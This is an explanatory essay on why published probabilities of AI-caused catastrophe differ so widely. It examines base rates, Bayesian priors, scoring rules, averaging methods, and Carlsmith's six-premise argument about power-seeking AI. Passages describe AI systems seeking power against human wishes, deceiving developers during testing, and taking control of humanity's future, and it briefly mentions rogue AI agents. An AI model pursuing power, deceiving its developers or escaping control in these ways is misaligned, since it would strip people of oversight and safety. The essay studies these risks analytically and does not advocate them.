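# How methods of judging probability shape disagreement over AI risk estimates

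## What does a probability of AI catastrophe mean, and who gives which number?

A probability of AI catastrophe, informally called P(doom), is someone's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The exact event varies by speaker. Public estimates range from 99.99% down to figures so small that the people who hold them rarely state them, and informed people who argue about them for months tend to end up roughly where they started. They may disagree about AI, but they may also disagree about what justifies stating a probability at all, whether that is a record of past events, a careful weighing of everything known, or a forecaster's measured accuracy.

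### The public estimates

Numbers like these circulated among AI researchers for years before most people heard of them. They reached a wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and accused the leading AI labs of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied in support and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Marcus, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026). Hubinger also considers the current risk low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026), so almost all of that 10% presumably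 comes from systems that nobody has built yet.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a larger number a year earlier. When an interviewer asked for his P(doom) at a Washington summit in September 2025, Amodei said he hated the term and then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) recounts. He gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well". This leaves no room for a middling future, which suggests he was giving a rough sense of the odds rather than carefully dividing up the possibilities.

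Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Two months later he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that he saw a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He put that risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. A week later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers proceed at full speed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, points out that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

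Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the best-known name at the low end. He isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. (In the article, the headline's "zero concerns" are about a recent string of incidents with rogue AI agents.) The closest thing to an estimate from LeCun is a comparison quoted by Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*: doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". People often list his estimate as "near zero", but the comparison only sets an upper limit, and LeCun didn't give the probability of nuclear holocaust needed to turn that limit into a number.

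Scribner also lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning neural network pioneer, at 10% to 20%. These people chose to speak up or were asked by journalists, so they aren't a representative sample of expert opinion. Panels of AI specialists and trained forecasters have mostly produced lower medians.

### Different events, different deadlines

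Hubinger gives a 10% probability that all humans die. Christiano's estimate is for an AI takeover, which he defined as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process, but a takeover in which nobody died would still count. Amodei's estimate is for things going "really, really badly", which doesn't specify an event.

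Published definitions vary. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take p(doom) to refer typically to the probability of human extinction within the 21st century. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish catastrophic risks, which affect about 10% of the world's population but allow for recovery, from existential risks, from which humanity never recovers its potential. Forecasting studies usually define catastrophe by the number of deaths, and "AI catastrophe" here means an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of living people die within five years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, though the wording varies between studies. Neither category contains the other. An engineered plague that killed 15% of humanity and then ended would be an AI catastrophe but not an existential one, while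 a permanent AI-run dictatorship could be existential on Grey and Segerie's definition even if it killed nobody.

Two people who agree about the risks can quote different numbers if they are describing different outcomes. Suppose both think that an AI takeover has a 40% chance of happening, and that a takeover would have a one in four chance of killing everyone. If one quotes the 40% chance of takeover and the other quotes the 10% chance of extinction through takeover, they will seem to the public to disagree by a factor of four.

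Deadlines also change what an estimate means. If the risk were constant from year to year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1% a year, while a 10% chance every year would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, over the decade. These conversions are crude because neither Hubinger nor Christiano believes the risk is constant (Christiano says that much of it lies beyond the next year), but their 10% estimates are clearly not equivalent.

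Some estimates depend on conditions. Growiec and Prettner distinguish unconditional P(doom) from P(doom|TAI), the chance of extinction if someone builds transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Someone who puts P(doom|TAI) at 20% and the chance of anyone building TAI at 50% has an unconditional estimate of about 10%. Christiano's 50-50 estimate is also conditional, on development at full speed. Conditions can also change when others repeat an estimate. Maxwell attaches "without proper safeguards" to Hubinger's 10%, but the phrase does not appear in the post that Marcus reproduces.

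Part of the gap between estimates comes from differing definitions, and some of it would disappear if everyone named an event, a date and a condition. Some would remain, since Hubinger and LeCun have both spoken specifically about the end of humanity, and Hubinger thinks the chance exceeds 10% within a decade while LeCun doesn't worry about it at all.

### Three ways to judge a forecast of rain

Suppose a small town's archivist is asked whether it will rain tomorrow. She finds that rain fell on 30 of the last 100 comparable days, so she puts the chance at 30%. She is using the frequentist approach, which means accepting a probability only when it rests on how often comparable events have occurred. Richard von Mises, an Austrian-born mathematician, gave the idea a strict form in 1919, defining a probability as the frequency that an endless series of trials would settle on. The 100 days are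 the archivist's reference class, the past events she treats as comparable to the one she is forecasting. The 30% is the base rate, or how often the event occurred within that class. She had to choose the class, and if she had counted only days that followed a sharp drop in air pressure, she might have got 60%.

The Bayesian approach treats a probability as a degree of belief that must be coherent and must change with the evidence, even for one-off events. A farmer who starts from the same 30% chance of rain, for example, moves to 70% when he sees a dark bank of cloud coming in from the west. The 30% was his prior, the probability he held before taking the clouds into account. Degrees of belief are incoherent if betting on them can guarantee a loss. Someone who gives 70% to rain and 50% to no rain should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket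 worth $1 if it stays dry, which means paying $1.20 for a certain return of $1. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, worked out this view in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at it independently a few years later. People have long disputed whether it justifies assigning probabilities to unrepeatable events.

A couple planning an outdoor wedding check the TV forecaster's record instead of consulting weather archives or looking at the sky. They find that when she said 70%, it rained about 70% of the time. This match between stated probabilities and outcomes is called calibration. The couple are using the performance-scored approach, which means trusting a probability according to the measured accuracy of the person or system that gives it. The approach owes most to Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau who published a formula for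 grading forecasts in 1950.

### How scoring works

A formula of this kind is a scoring rule. To compute the Brier score in its usual modern form, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then square the distance between that and the forecast p:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

A 70% forecast followed by rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25 every time.

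The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The logarithmic score for a 70% forecast followed by rain is −ln(0.7), or about 0.36. Lower is better, as with the other rule. Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe, which is the main reason people use them instead of something simpler.

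The Brier score and the logarithmic score treat rare events differently. Suppose one forecaster gave a disaster a 1% chance, another gave it 0.01%, and the disaster happened. Their Brier scores would be almost identical, at 0.98 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 9.2. Anyone who had said exactly zero would get an infinite logarithmic penalty. The choice of score therefore matters for AI risk, where one camp's estimates are near 0% and another's are near 100%.

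Good calibration is also not enough to make forecasts informative. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet. Their average Brier score is 0.21. A colleague who says 90% on a fifth of the days and 15% on the rest, and is right about both frequencies, is also perfectly calibrated but has a better average score of 0.12.

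The wedding couple have hundreds of graded forecasts to rely on, but nobody has such a record for extinction. If humanity has survived to September 2036, a 10% forecast of extinction will score 0.01, which is better than the better weather forecaster's average, and a 0.1% forecast will score 0.000001. Both scores look excellent, but one decade of survival is very weak evidence about which forecast was sensible.

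### Three questions that people run together

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: what a probability is, how to compute one, and whose to believe. Von Mises, Ramsey and de Finetti were mainly arguing about what a probability is. Base rates and Bayesian updating are ways to compute one. Brier's formula helps decide whose to believe, and it works equally well on the archivist's 30% and the farmer's 70% because it doesn't depend on a particular definition of probability.

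*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) mixes three kinds of objection to Hubinger's 10% estimate, and a reader could accept any one while rejecting the other two. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, objects to how the number was computed, because nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and the estimate comes from no data and no model. He also objects to what such numbers are, calling them "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment", a description a Bayesian would accept. His other objection is about whom to trust, since no established field has a track record of predicting this kind of event.

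Few people follow only one of the three approaches. Superforecasters, generalists selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, typically combine all three. They start from a base rate, adjust it for other evidence, and owe their reputation to their track record. Frequentists also use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, when all the inputs are frequencies. Hinton gives an estimate of 10% to 20%, but he also told CNN, in a remark that Scribner quotes, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". A strict frequentist would take that as an admission that the estimate is unfounded, while a Bayesian would find it a reasonable thing to say about a weakly supported belief.

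The hypothesis being tested is that people accept or reject an AI risk number partly based on whether they already regard the way it was produced as legitimate. Gold fits this hypothesis well. He says that AI poses serious risks and that it's reasonable to warn the public about them, but he wants to drop the probability, which he considers made up. But he also has other complaints, including that Hubinger is too early in his career to count as an expert and that frightening people like this is irresponsible.

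Other critics say little about method. Marcus asks how superintelligence plus a motive would lead to killing every human, and says he has never seen anyone in the worried camp give a sophisticated answer. LeCun told Forlini that the misbehaving agents were doing exactly what people had asked, inside badly designed containment, and that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push". Someone could hold these views about machines and motives under any theory of probability.

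One way to test whether method drives the disagreement is to check whether people hold low and high estimates to the same standard. LeCun's comparison with nuclear war, like Hubinger's 10%, is not based on any record of AI extinctions, and no scored forecasting record supports it. Anyone who objects to Hubinger's method should therefore object to LeCun's too. If people demand data for high estimates but accept low ones without it, their view of AI is probably determining which methods they accept, and the hypothesis has cause and effect reversed.

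## How can the same evidence lead to different numbers?

Suppose engineers have switched on 100 machines of the same design, and none has caused a catastrophe. Everyone accepts this record and agrees that the next machine is just like the others. People can still give different probabilities that it will cause a catastrophe, but the differences are fairly small. They are much larger when people disagree about whether the record applies to the next machine at all, as they do with AI.

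### A clean record

The observed frequency is 0 in 100, but few people would conclude that the risk is zero. A machine that fails once in 500 uses would get through 100 trials without a failure about 82% of the time. Frequentists therefore usually also report an upper bound, the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with the record.

If every machine has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the trials don't affect one another, the chance of 100 clean trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That is 37% if p is 1%, and only 0.6% if p is 5%. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had just a 5% chance:

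(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

Statisticians often shorten this to 3 divided by the number of trials. The result is an upper bound, not a best guess. To a strict frequentist, p is a fixed but unknown number, so the 95% describes the method, not the chance that p is below 3%. Someone who calculated bounds this way many times would put them at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

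A Bayesian needs a prior for p. The uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the trials. The clean record then multiplies the plausibility of each value by (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which all but eliminates the high failure rates. The average of what remains, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, is:

∫ p(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ dp = 1/102 ≈ 1%

After 100 trials with no failures, the estimated chance of failure on the next trial depends on the prior, which is the weight given to each possible failure rate before seeing the evidence. A uniform prior gives every rate equal weight, which amounts to adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. It gives 1/102, or about 1%. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1, which amounts to adding half a failure and half a success. It gives 0.5/101, or about 0.5%.

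Some of the gap between 3% and 0.5% comes from comparing a cautious upper limit with an average. A Bayesian with the uniform prior can compute a 95% upper limit too, and gets 2.9%. The number of trials matters more than the choice of formula:

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Average, uniform prior | Average, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
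| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Both priors are weak, so 100 trials outweigh them. A strong prior would have more influence. Someone who had expected a 30% failure rate as firmly as if they had already watched 30 machines out of 100 fail would estimate 30/200, or 15%, after the same 100 failure-free trials.

### Which events count as trials?

With machines of one design, it is obvious what to count as a trial, but with AI someone has to decide. They could list 100 major technologies, from the steam engine to the mobile phone, note that none of them wiped out humanity, and put the risk from AI at about 1%. This works only if they consider AI and the 100 technologies exchangeable, a term from de Finetti's subjective theory of probability. It means that the probability they give to any pattern of outcomes depends only on how many catastrophes it contains, not on which technologies caused them.

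Exchangeability is a demanding condition. If people had learned, before any of the 101 technologies was invented, that exactly one would cause a catastrophe, anyone who treated the technologies as exchangeable would have to give AI a 1 in 101 chance of being that one, the same as the bicycle. Anyone who would consider AI or nuclear weapons more likely than the rest doesn't regard the list as exchangeable and can't get an estimate for AI by plugging 100 into the formula.

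Limiting the list to things more like advanced AI soon leaves very few trials. There are none for machines far more capable than people at nearly everything, so the uniform and Jeffreys priors both give 50%, and the upper bound is 100%. Those figures reflect a lack of data, so they are no reason for alarm.

One could also pick a class with a worse record. Some people who worry about AI point out that humans, a more intelligent species, came to control what happens to chimpanzees. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

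Even thousands of data points may not help estimate the worst case. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a list of over 13,000 terrorist attacks from a 50-year period. Attacks become steadily rarer as the death toll rises, and he extends that trend to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over the next 50 years. He advises against taking the estimate very seriously, because the trend holds over about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more. If the trend line bent slightly downward, the estimate would be at least a thousand times smaller. He says a similar count of deaths from AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI and not the future systems people worry about.

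Whether someone is a frequentist or a Bayesian doesn't determine their estimate of AI risk. Two frequentists can accept the same rule for what makes a probability legitimate and still reach different results because they disagree about AI. One who sees AI as one more technology gets an upper bound of 3%, while one who sees it as unlike anything before has no comparable record and therefore no usable number.

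### Combining the record with an argument

People who aren't sure whether the record applies can combine it with an estimate that comes from arguments about how AI might behave:

P = w × base-rate estimate + (1 − w) × argument-based estimate

Here w is the probability that the record is the right guide. Suppose the base-rate estimate is 0.1% and the argument-based estimate is 30%. (These figures are an illustration, not a reconstruction of anyone's reasoning.)

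| Trust in the record (w) | Calculation | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.099% + 0.3% | about 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% + 3% | about 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% + 15% | about 15% |

Two people who accept the same record and the same argument can reach estimates almost 40 times apart if one gives the record a weight (w) of 99% and the other gives it 50%. An estimate below 1% requires a w of at least about 97%. The base rate hardly matters unless w is very high. When w is 90%, lowering the base rate from 0.1% to one in a million only reduces the estimate from 3.1% to 3.0%.

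The formula draws on *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which discusses safety assessments for particle physics experiments. The paper points out that a risk assessment gives only the probability of disaster assuming that its main argument is correct. If a safety report puts the danger at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious error, then most of the remaining risk lies in the possibility of error. Likewise, the 30% from an alarming argument counts only to the extent that the argument's reasoning holds up.

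A strict frequentist would reject the formula because w is not the frequency of anything. Using only the record then has the same effect as setting w to 1, so a commitment to one method can lower the estimate a great deal. But a Bayesian who has studied the arguments about AI and found them weak might also choose a w of 0.99. Readers therefore can't tell from a low estimate alone whether it came from the choice of method or from a judgment about the arguments.

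### Carlsmith's six premises

Argument-based estimates often come from breaking a scenario into steps and multiplying together the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps happen. The best-known application to AI is the report Carlsmith wrote in 2021 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against human wishes would cause an existential catastrophe, which he defined as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

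The systems he had in mind would outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power could help those plans succeed.

| Premise, assuming all those above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
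| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the premise about difficulty only a 40% chance, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless the systems were deceiving their developers. He gave a 35% chance that the damage would stay below $1 trillion, since he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings and companies to have strong incentives to avoid expensive mistakes. He noted that even $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that damage on that scale is far less severe than humans losing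 control.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the six premises. The original numbers predate ChatGPT and are now more useful as an example of the method than as a forecast. Someone who today treated the first premise as certain and kept his original numbers for the other five would get 7.9%.

Carlsmith didn't claim much precision. Multiplying the lowest values he found reasonable for each premise gave about 1%, multiplying the highest gave about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that the story was "a very specific way things could go", and that he had discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues who already shared the concern. He tried to allow for both doubts in his figures, so his 5% already includes some of the scepticism that w represents in the formula.

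### Do chains of premises bias the answer?

Multiplying the probabilities of each step appeals to sceptics who distrust long arguments for AI doom, because a story can sound convincing at every step and still be unlikely overall. Ten steps with a 90% chance each multiply to only about 35%. Carlsmith warns that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to go wrong.

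The opposite worry is that splitting a claim into enough steps can make almost anything look improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the last two, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's reasoning.

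Yudkowsky blames three habits for estimates that come out too low when people multiply the probabilities of successive stages. People don't revise the later probabilities enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, because an answer like 95% sounds overconfident, and multiplying several middling probabilities gives a small one.

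Multiplying the chances of passing several stages can give far too low an estimate if the later chances aren't revised to assume success at the earlier stages. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages and is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Considered alone, each stage has a 50% chance of being passed, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, so the chance of passing the second is 82%, and the chance of then passing the third is 89%. The correct product for all six stages is 27%, about 17 times as high.

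AI estimates can go wrong in the same way. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, takes issue with a five-step estimate by a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog:

- 90% that someone eventually builds superintelligent agents
- 30% that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned
- 30% that more sophisticated methods then fail as well
- 40% that no near miss prompts people to shut them down
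- 80% that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone

Bentham's Bulldog multiplies the probabilities of the steps and gets 2.6%, which he considers an insane risk to run. But if ordinary training failed, that would be some evidence that alignment is hard, so the chance that better methods also fail should rise. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he did condition each step on the ones before it. Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog still didn't adjust enough and left out other routes to disaster, such as people gradually losing influence to AI systems that outcompete them.

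Yudkowsky's case has weaknesses too. One surprising nominee doesn't show that 2% was a foolish estimate. titotal agrees that it was far too low, but points out that anyone who ignored the many stages of a primary would have overrated short-lived front-runners like Herman Cain. Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics works. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because he found them much less likely. He also wanted more examples of people using the approach, and evidence of whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

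Splitting a question into parts can raise an estimate as well as lower it. Harms imagines someone who splits the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each one, which implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a related error, in which someone lists many separate routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates the probability of each. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 40%. If the true figure for each route is 0.5%, the total should be 5%.

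*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates's entry in a 2022 essay contest, reports a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They estimated the chance that AI, once somebody has invented a general form of it, escapes control and causes a catastrophe by permanently disempowering humanity. They did this both directly and by giving probabilities for six steps modelled on Carlsmith's. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, and the product of the average answers to the six steps was 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. In this survey, splitting the question into steps lowered the answer by only about a fifth for the whole group and a quarter for the self-described experts. The respondents may have adjusted their answers to match, so the effect could be larger for people who never make a direct estimate.

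Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, put his own quick numbers on the argument and got 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares says that even this seems a bit low to him, probably in part because of the multiple-stage fallacy. But he takes the gap between 5% and 77% as a sign of significant disagreement about AI itself. The survey suggests he is right, since the splitting effect it found is far too small to explain the gap.

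### Which average?

Anyone who consults several people has to combine their answers, and the choice of average can change the result as much as the choice of people. Take the 30% and the 0.1% again, now as the estimates of two experts. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by two, which gives about 15%, the same as setting w to 0.5. The main alternative converts each probability to odds, p/(1 − p), and takes the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product when there are two estimates:

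30% → 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.429

0.1% → 0.001/0.999 ≈ 0.001

√(0.429 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0207

That converts back to a probability of about 2%. Both rules weight the two experts equally, although one could instead weight them by their past accuracy.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean with an example in which one expert gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and each is equally likely to be the one who is right. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens is then worth either 1 cent or 10 cents, so its fair price is the arithmetic mean, 5.5 cents. The geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%, and anyone who sold tickets for 3.2 cents would expect to lose money.

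A different advantage of the geometric mean is that it fits with Bayesian updating. Suppose the experts who gave 30% and 0.1% both see new evidence that is three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by three, and the geometric mean of the odds also triples, so averaging before or after the update gives the same result. With the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, updating first gives 28%, while averaging first gives 35%.

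So the right choice depends on why the experts differ. If one expert assumes that AI is like any other technology and the other assumes it isn't, at most one of them can be right, and the arithmetic mean makes sense. If both have already weighed all the arguments, including each other's, 2% is easier to defend.

Bates gets a much lower figure than 18.7% from the same survey. He borrowed a technique from earlier work on why astronomers see no sign of aliens. He picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Low answers have a disproportionate effect on the product because no answer at another step can exceed 100% to offset them. A 5% at any step, for example, caps the total at 5%. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, and the geometric mean of the odds was 1.6%, which Bates offers as the best estimate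 of the risk. The arithmetic mean of the same results was about 9.7%.

Critics objected to the 1.6% estimate. The essay treats each simulation result as a world we might be living in, and about 7.6% of the results put the risk above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6%. This objection seems correct. The arithmetic mean is the right summary of uncertainty about which world we are in, and in Bates's simulation it is nearly 10%. The essay's other main claim, that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, doesn't depend on the choice of average.

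The result depends on the random mixing, which breaks up consistent points of view. Suppose an optimist gives 20% to each of six steps and a pessimist gives 95%. Multiplying each person's six answers gives totals of 0.006% and 74%, with an arithmetic mean of 37%. Picking each step's answer at random from the two people lowers the mean to 3.6%, because most of the resulting chains contain several of the optimist's low answers. If the two differ because they have different overall pictures of AI, these mixed chains represent views that neither of them holds.

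In the actual survey, mixing different respondents' answers distorted the estimate less than that. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers together gives results with a geometric mean of 2.3% and an arithmetic mean of 17.3%. Mixing cut the arithmetic mean by a little under half, while switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean cut the estimate by a factor of more than seven.

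## Can a one-off event such as human extinction have a probability?

Many critics think any estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is worthless, which would make averaging such estimates pointless. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, give a systematic version of this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask how a forecaster could persuade someone who doesn't already believe the estimate.

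### No record and no theory

If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, everyone would ask for evidence. A forecaster could respond by pointing to past events (induction), deriving the figure from a trusted model (deduction), or asking people to trust the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three approaches fail for human extinction from AI.

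Car insurers use induction, estimating a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have crashed. Someone has to decide what "similar" means, but a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. In politics, it is harder to choose a reference class, the set of past events used for comparison. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that AI extinction differs from the other cases only in degree, since no reference class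 is ever clearly the correct one.

Humanity's long survival doesn't supply the missing data. Some researchers consider that record biased because nobody would be left to observe a human extinction, though Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it isn't. Even an unbiased record would cover only long-standing dangers such as supervolcanoes, not new ones such as AI.

To illustrate deduction, Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a case from Sherlock Holmes, who announces that he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect. He can be that precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel inside one of them. Few real problems allow such precise deduction, but asteroid impacts come close. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relationship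 between an impact's energy and its frequency. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide.

So they don't claim that something must have happened before it can have a probability. titotal's extrapolation from ordinary terrorist attacks to one that kills everyone has the same form as the asteroid estimate, but physics supports the asteroid curve and nothing comparable supports the terrorism curve. The nearest equivalent for AI is to guess how much computing power a human-level system needs by assuming it needs as much as a brain. That assumption is much shakier, and it has no bearing on loss of control.

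The remaining method is judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower than that. The forecasters' written explanations contained speculation that anyone might come up with. In one scenario, an AI accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

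A spread that wide shows that many of the estimates are badly wrong, but not that all are equally groundless, because a well-argued estimate would look the same in the data as a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor also make the kind of judgment they criticise when they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. No record or theory supports that "likely" either. They answer the charge of one-sidedness by putting the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That may be a fair principle of government, but it is no reason to think the risk is low.

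### Alexander's case for numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor say they "largely agree" with the blogger Scott Alexander that unique events can have probabilities in principle. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) first argues that percentages can express differences in likelihood that ordinary phrases miss. An expert might call it "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and also "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, which would take entirely new physics. More phrases could separate the two, but everyone would have to learn what each meant, and a percentage scale already makes the distinction. A space agency might also plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, and "unlikely" covers both.

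Molly Hickman, then working for the forecasting site Metaculus, made a similar point in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, and added that people can use numbers to show how they would react to news. She imagines someone who puts AI extinction at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to ten in a million, ten times the starting estimate. Hickman calls the increase tenfold, so she may have meant one in 100,000, which would be consistent. The slip supports her case, because nobody could have caught it if the person had gone from "negligible" to "worrying".

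Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't measure how much someone knows. He compares a fair coin, a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, and a mystery process whose outcomes someone has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without revealing how. He gives heads a 50% probability in all three cases and says people can ask separately how much evidence supports the figure.

This is right for a single bet, but the same evidence can affect the cases differently. After ten heads in a row, a coin known to be fair still has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. Someone who began by giving every possible bias of the suspect coin equal weight would now put its chance of heads at 11/12, or about 92%. Similarly, two people who both say 10% for human extinction from AI could react very differently to the same news, and we can't tell from the 10% alone which of them will change their mind.

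### Does success on elections carry over?

Alexander's main example is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record. Suppose they give Joe Biden a 17% chance of being impeached. Alexander says this number has properties that another number, such as 38%, lacks. Things they rate at 17% happen about 17% of the time, and other good forecasters and prediction markets tend to reach similar figures. Their estimate changes with the news by amounts most people find sensible. An oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who guessed. If anyone objects that it isn't a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way. He applies the term to his own estimate of 20% that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

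Nobody has shown that the 20% has these properties. There is no collection of similar forecasts to check it against. Good forecasters don't converge on this question, and a trader can't collect on a correct bet that everyone will die. People update on news, but not always in the same direction. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, gives the hypothetical example of an AI model that discovers a large number of security holes. One observer raises their estimate because they conclude that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them, while another lowers theirs because they expect the scare to make governments act.

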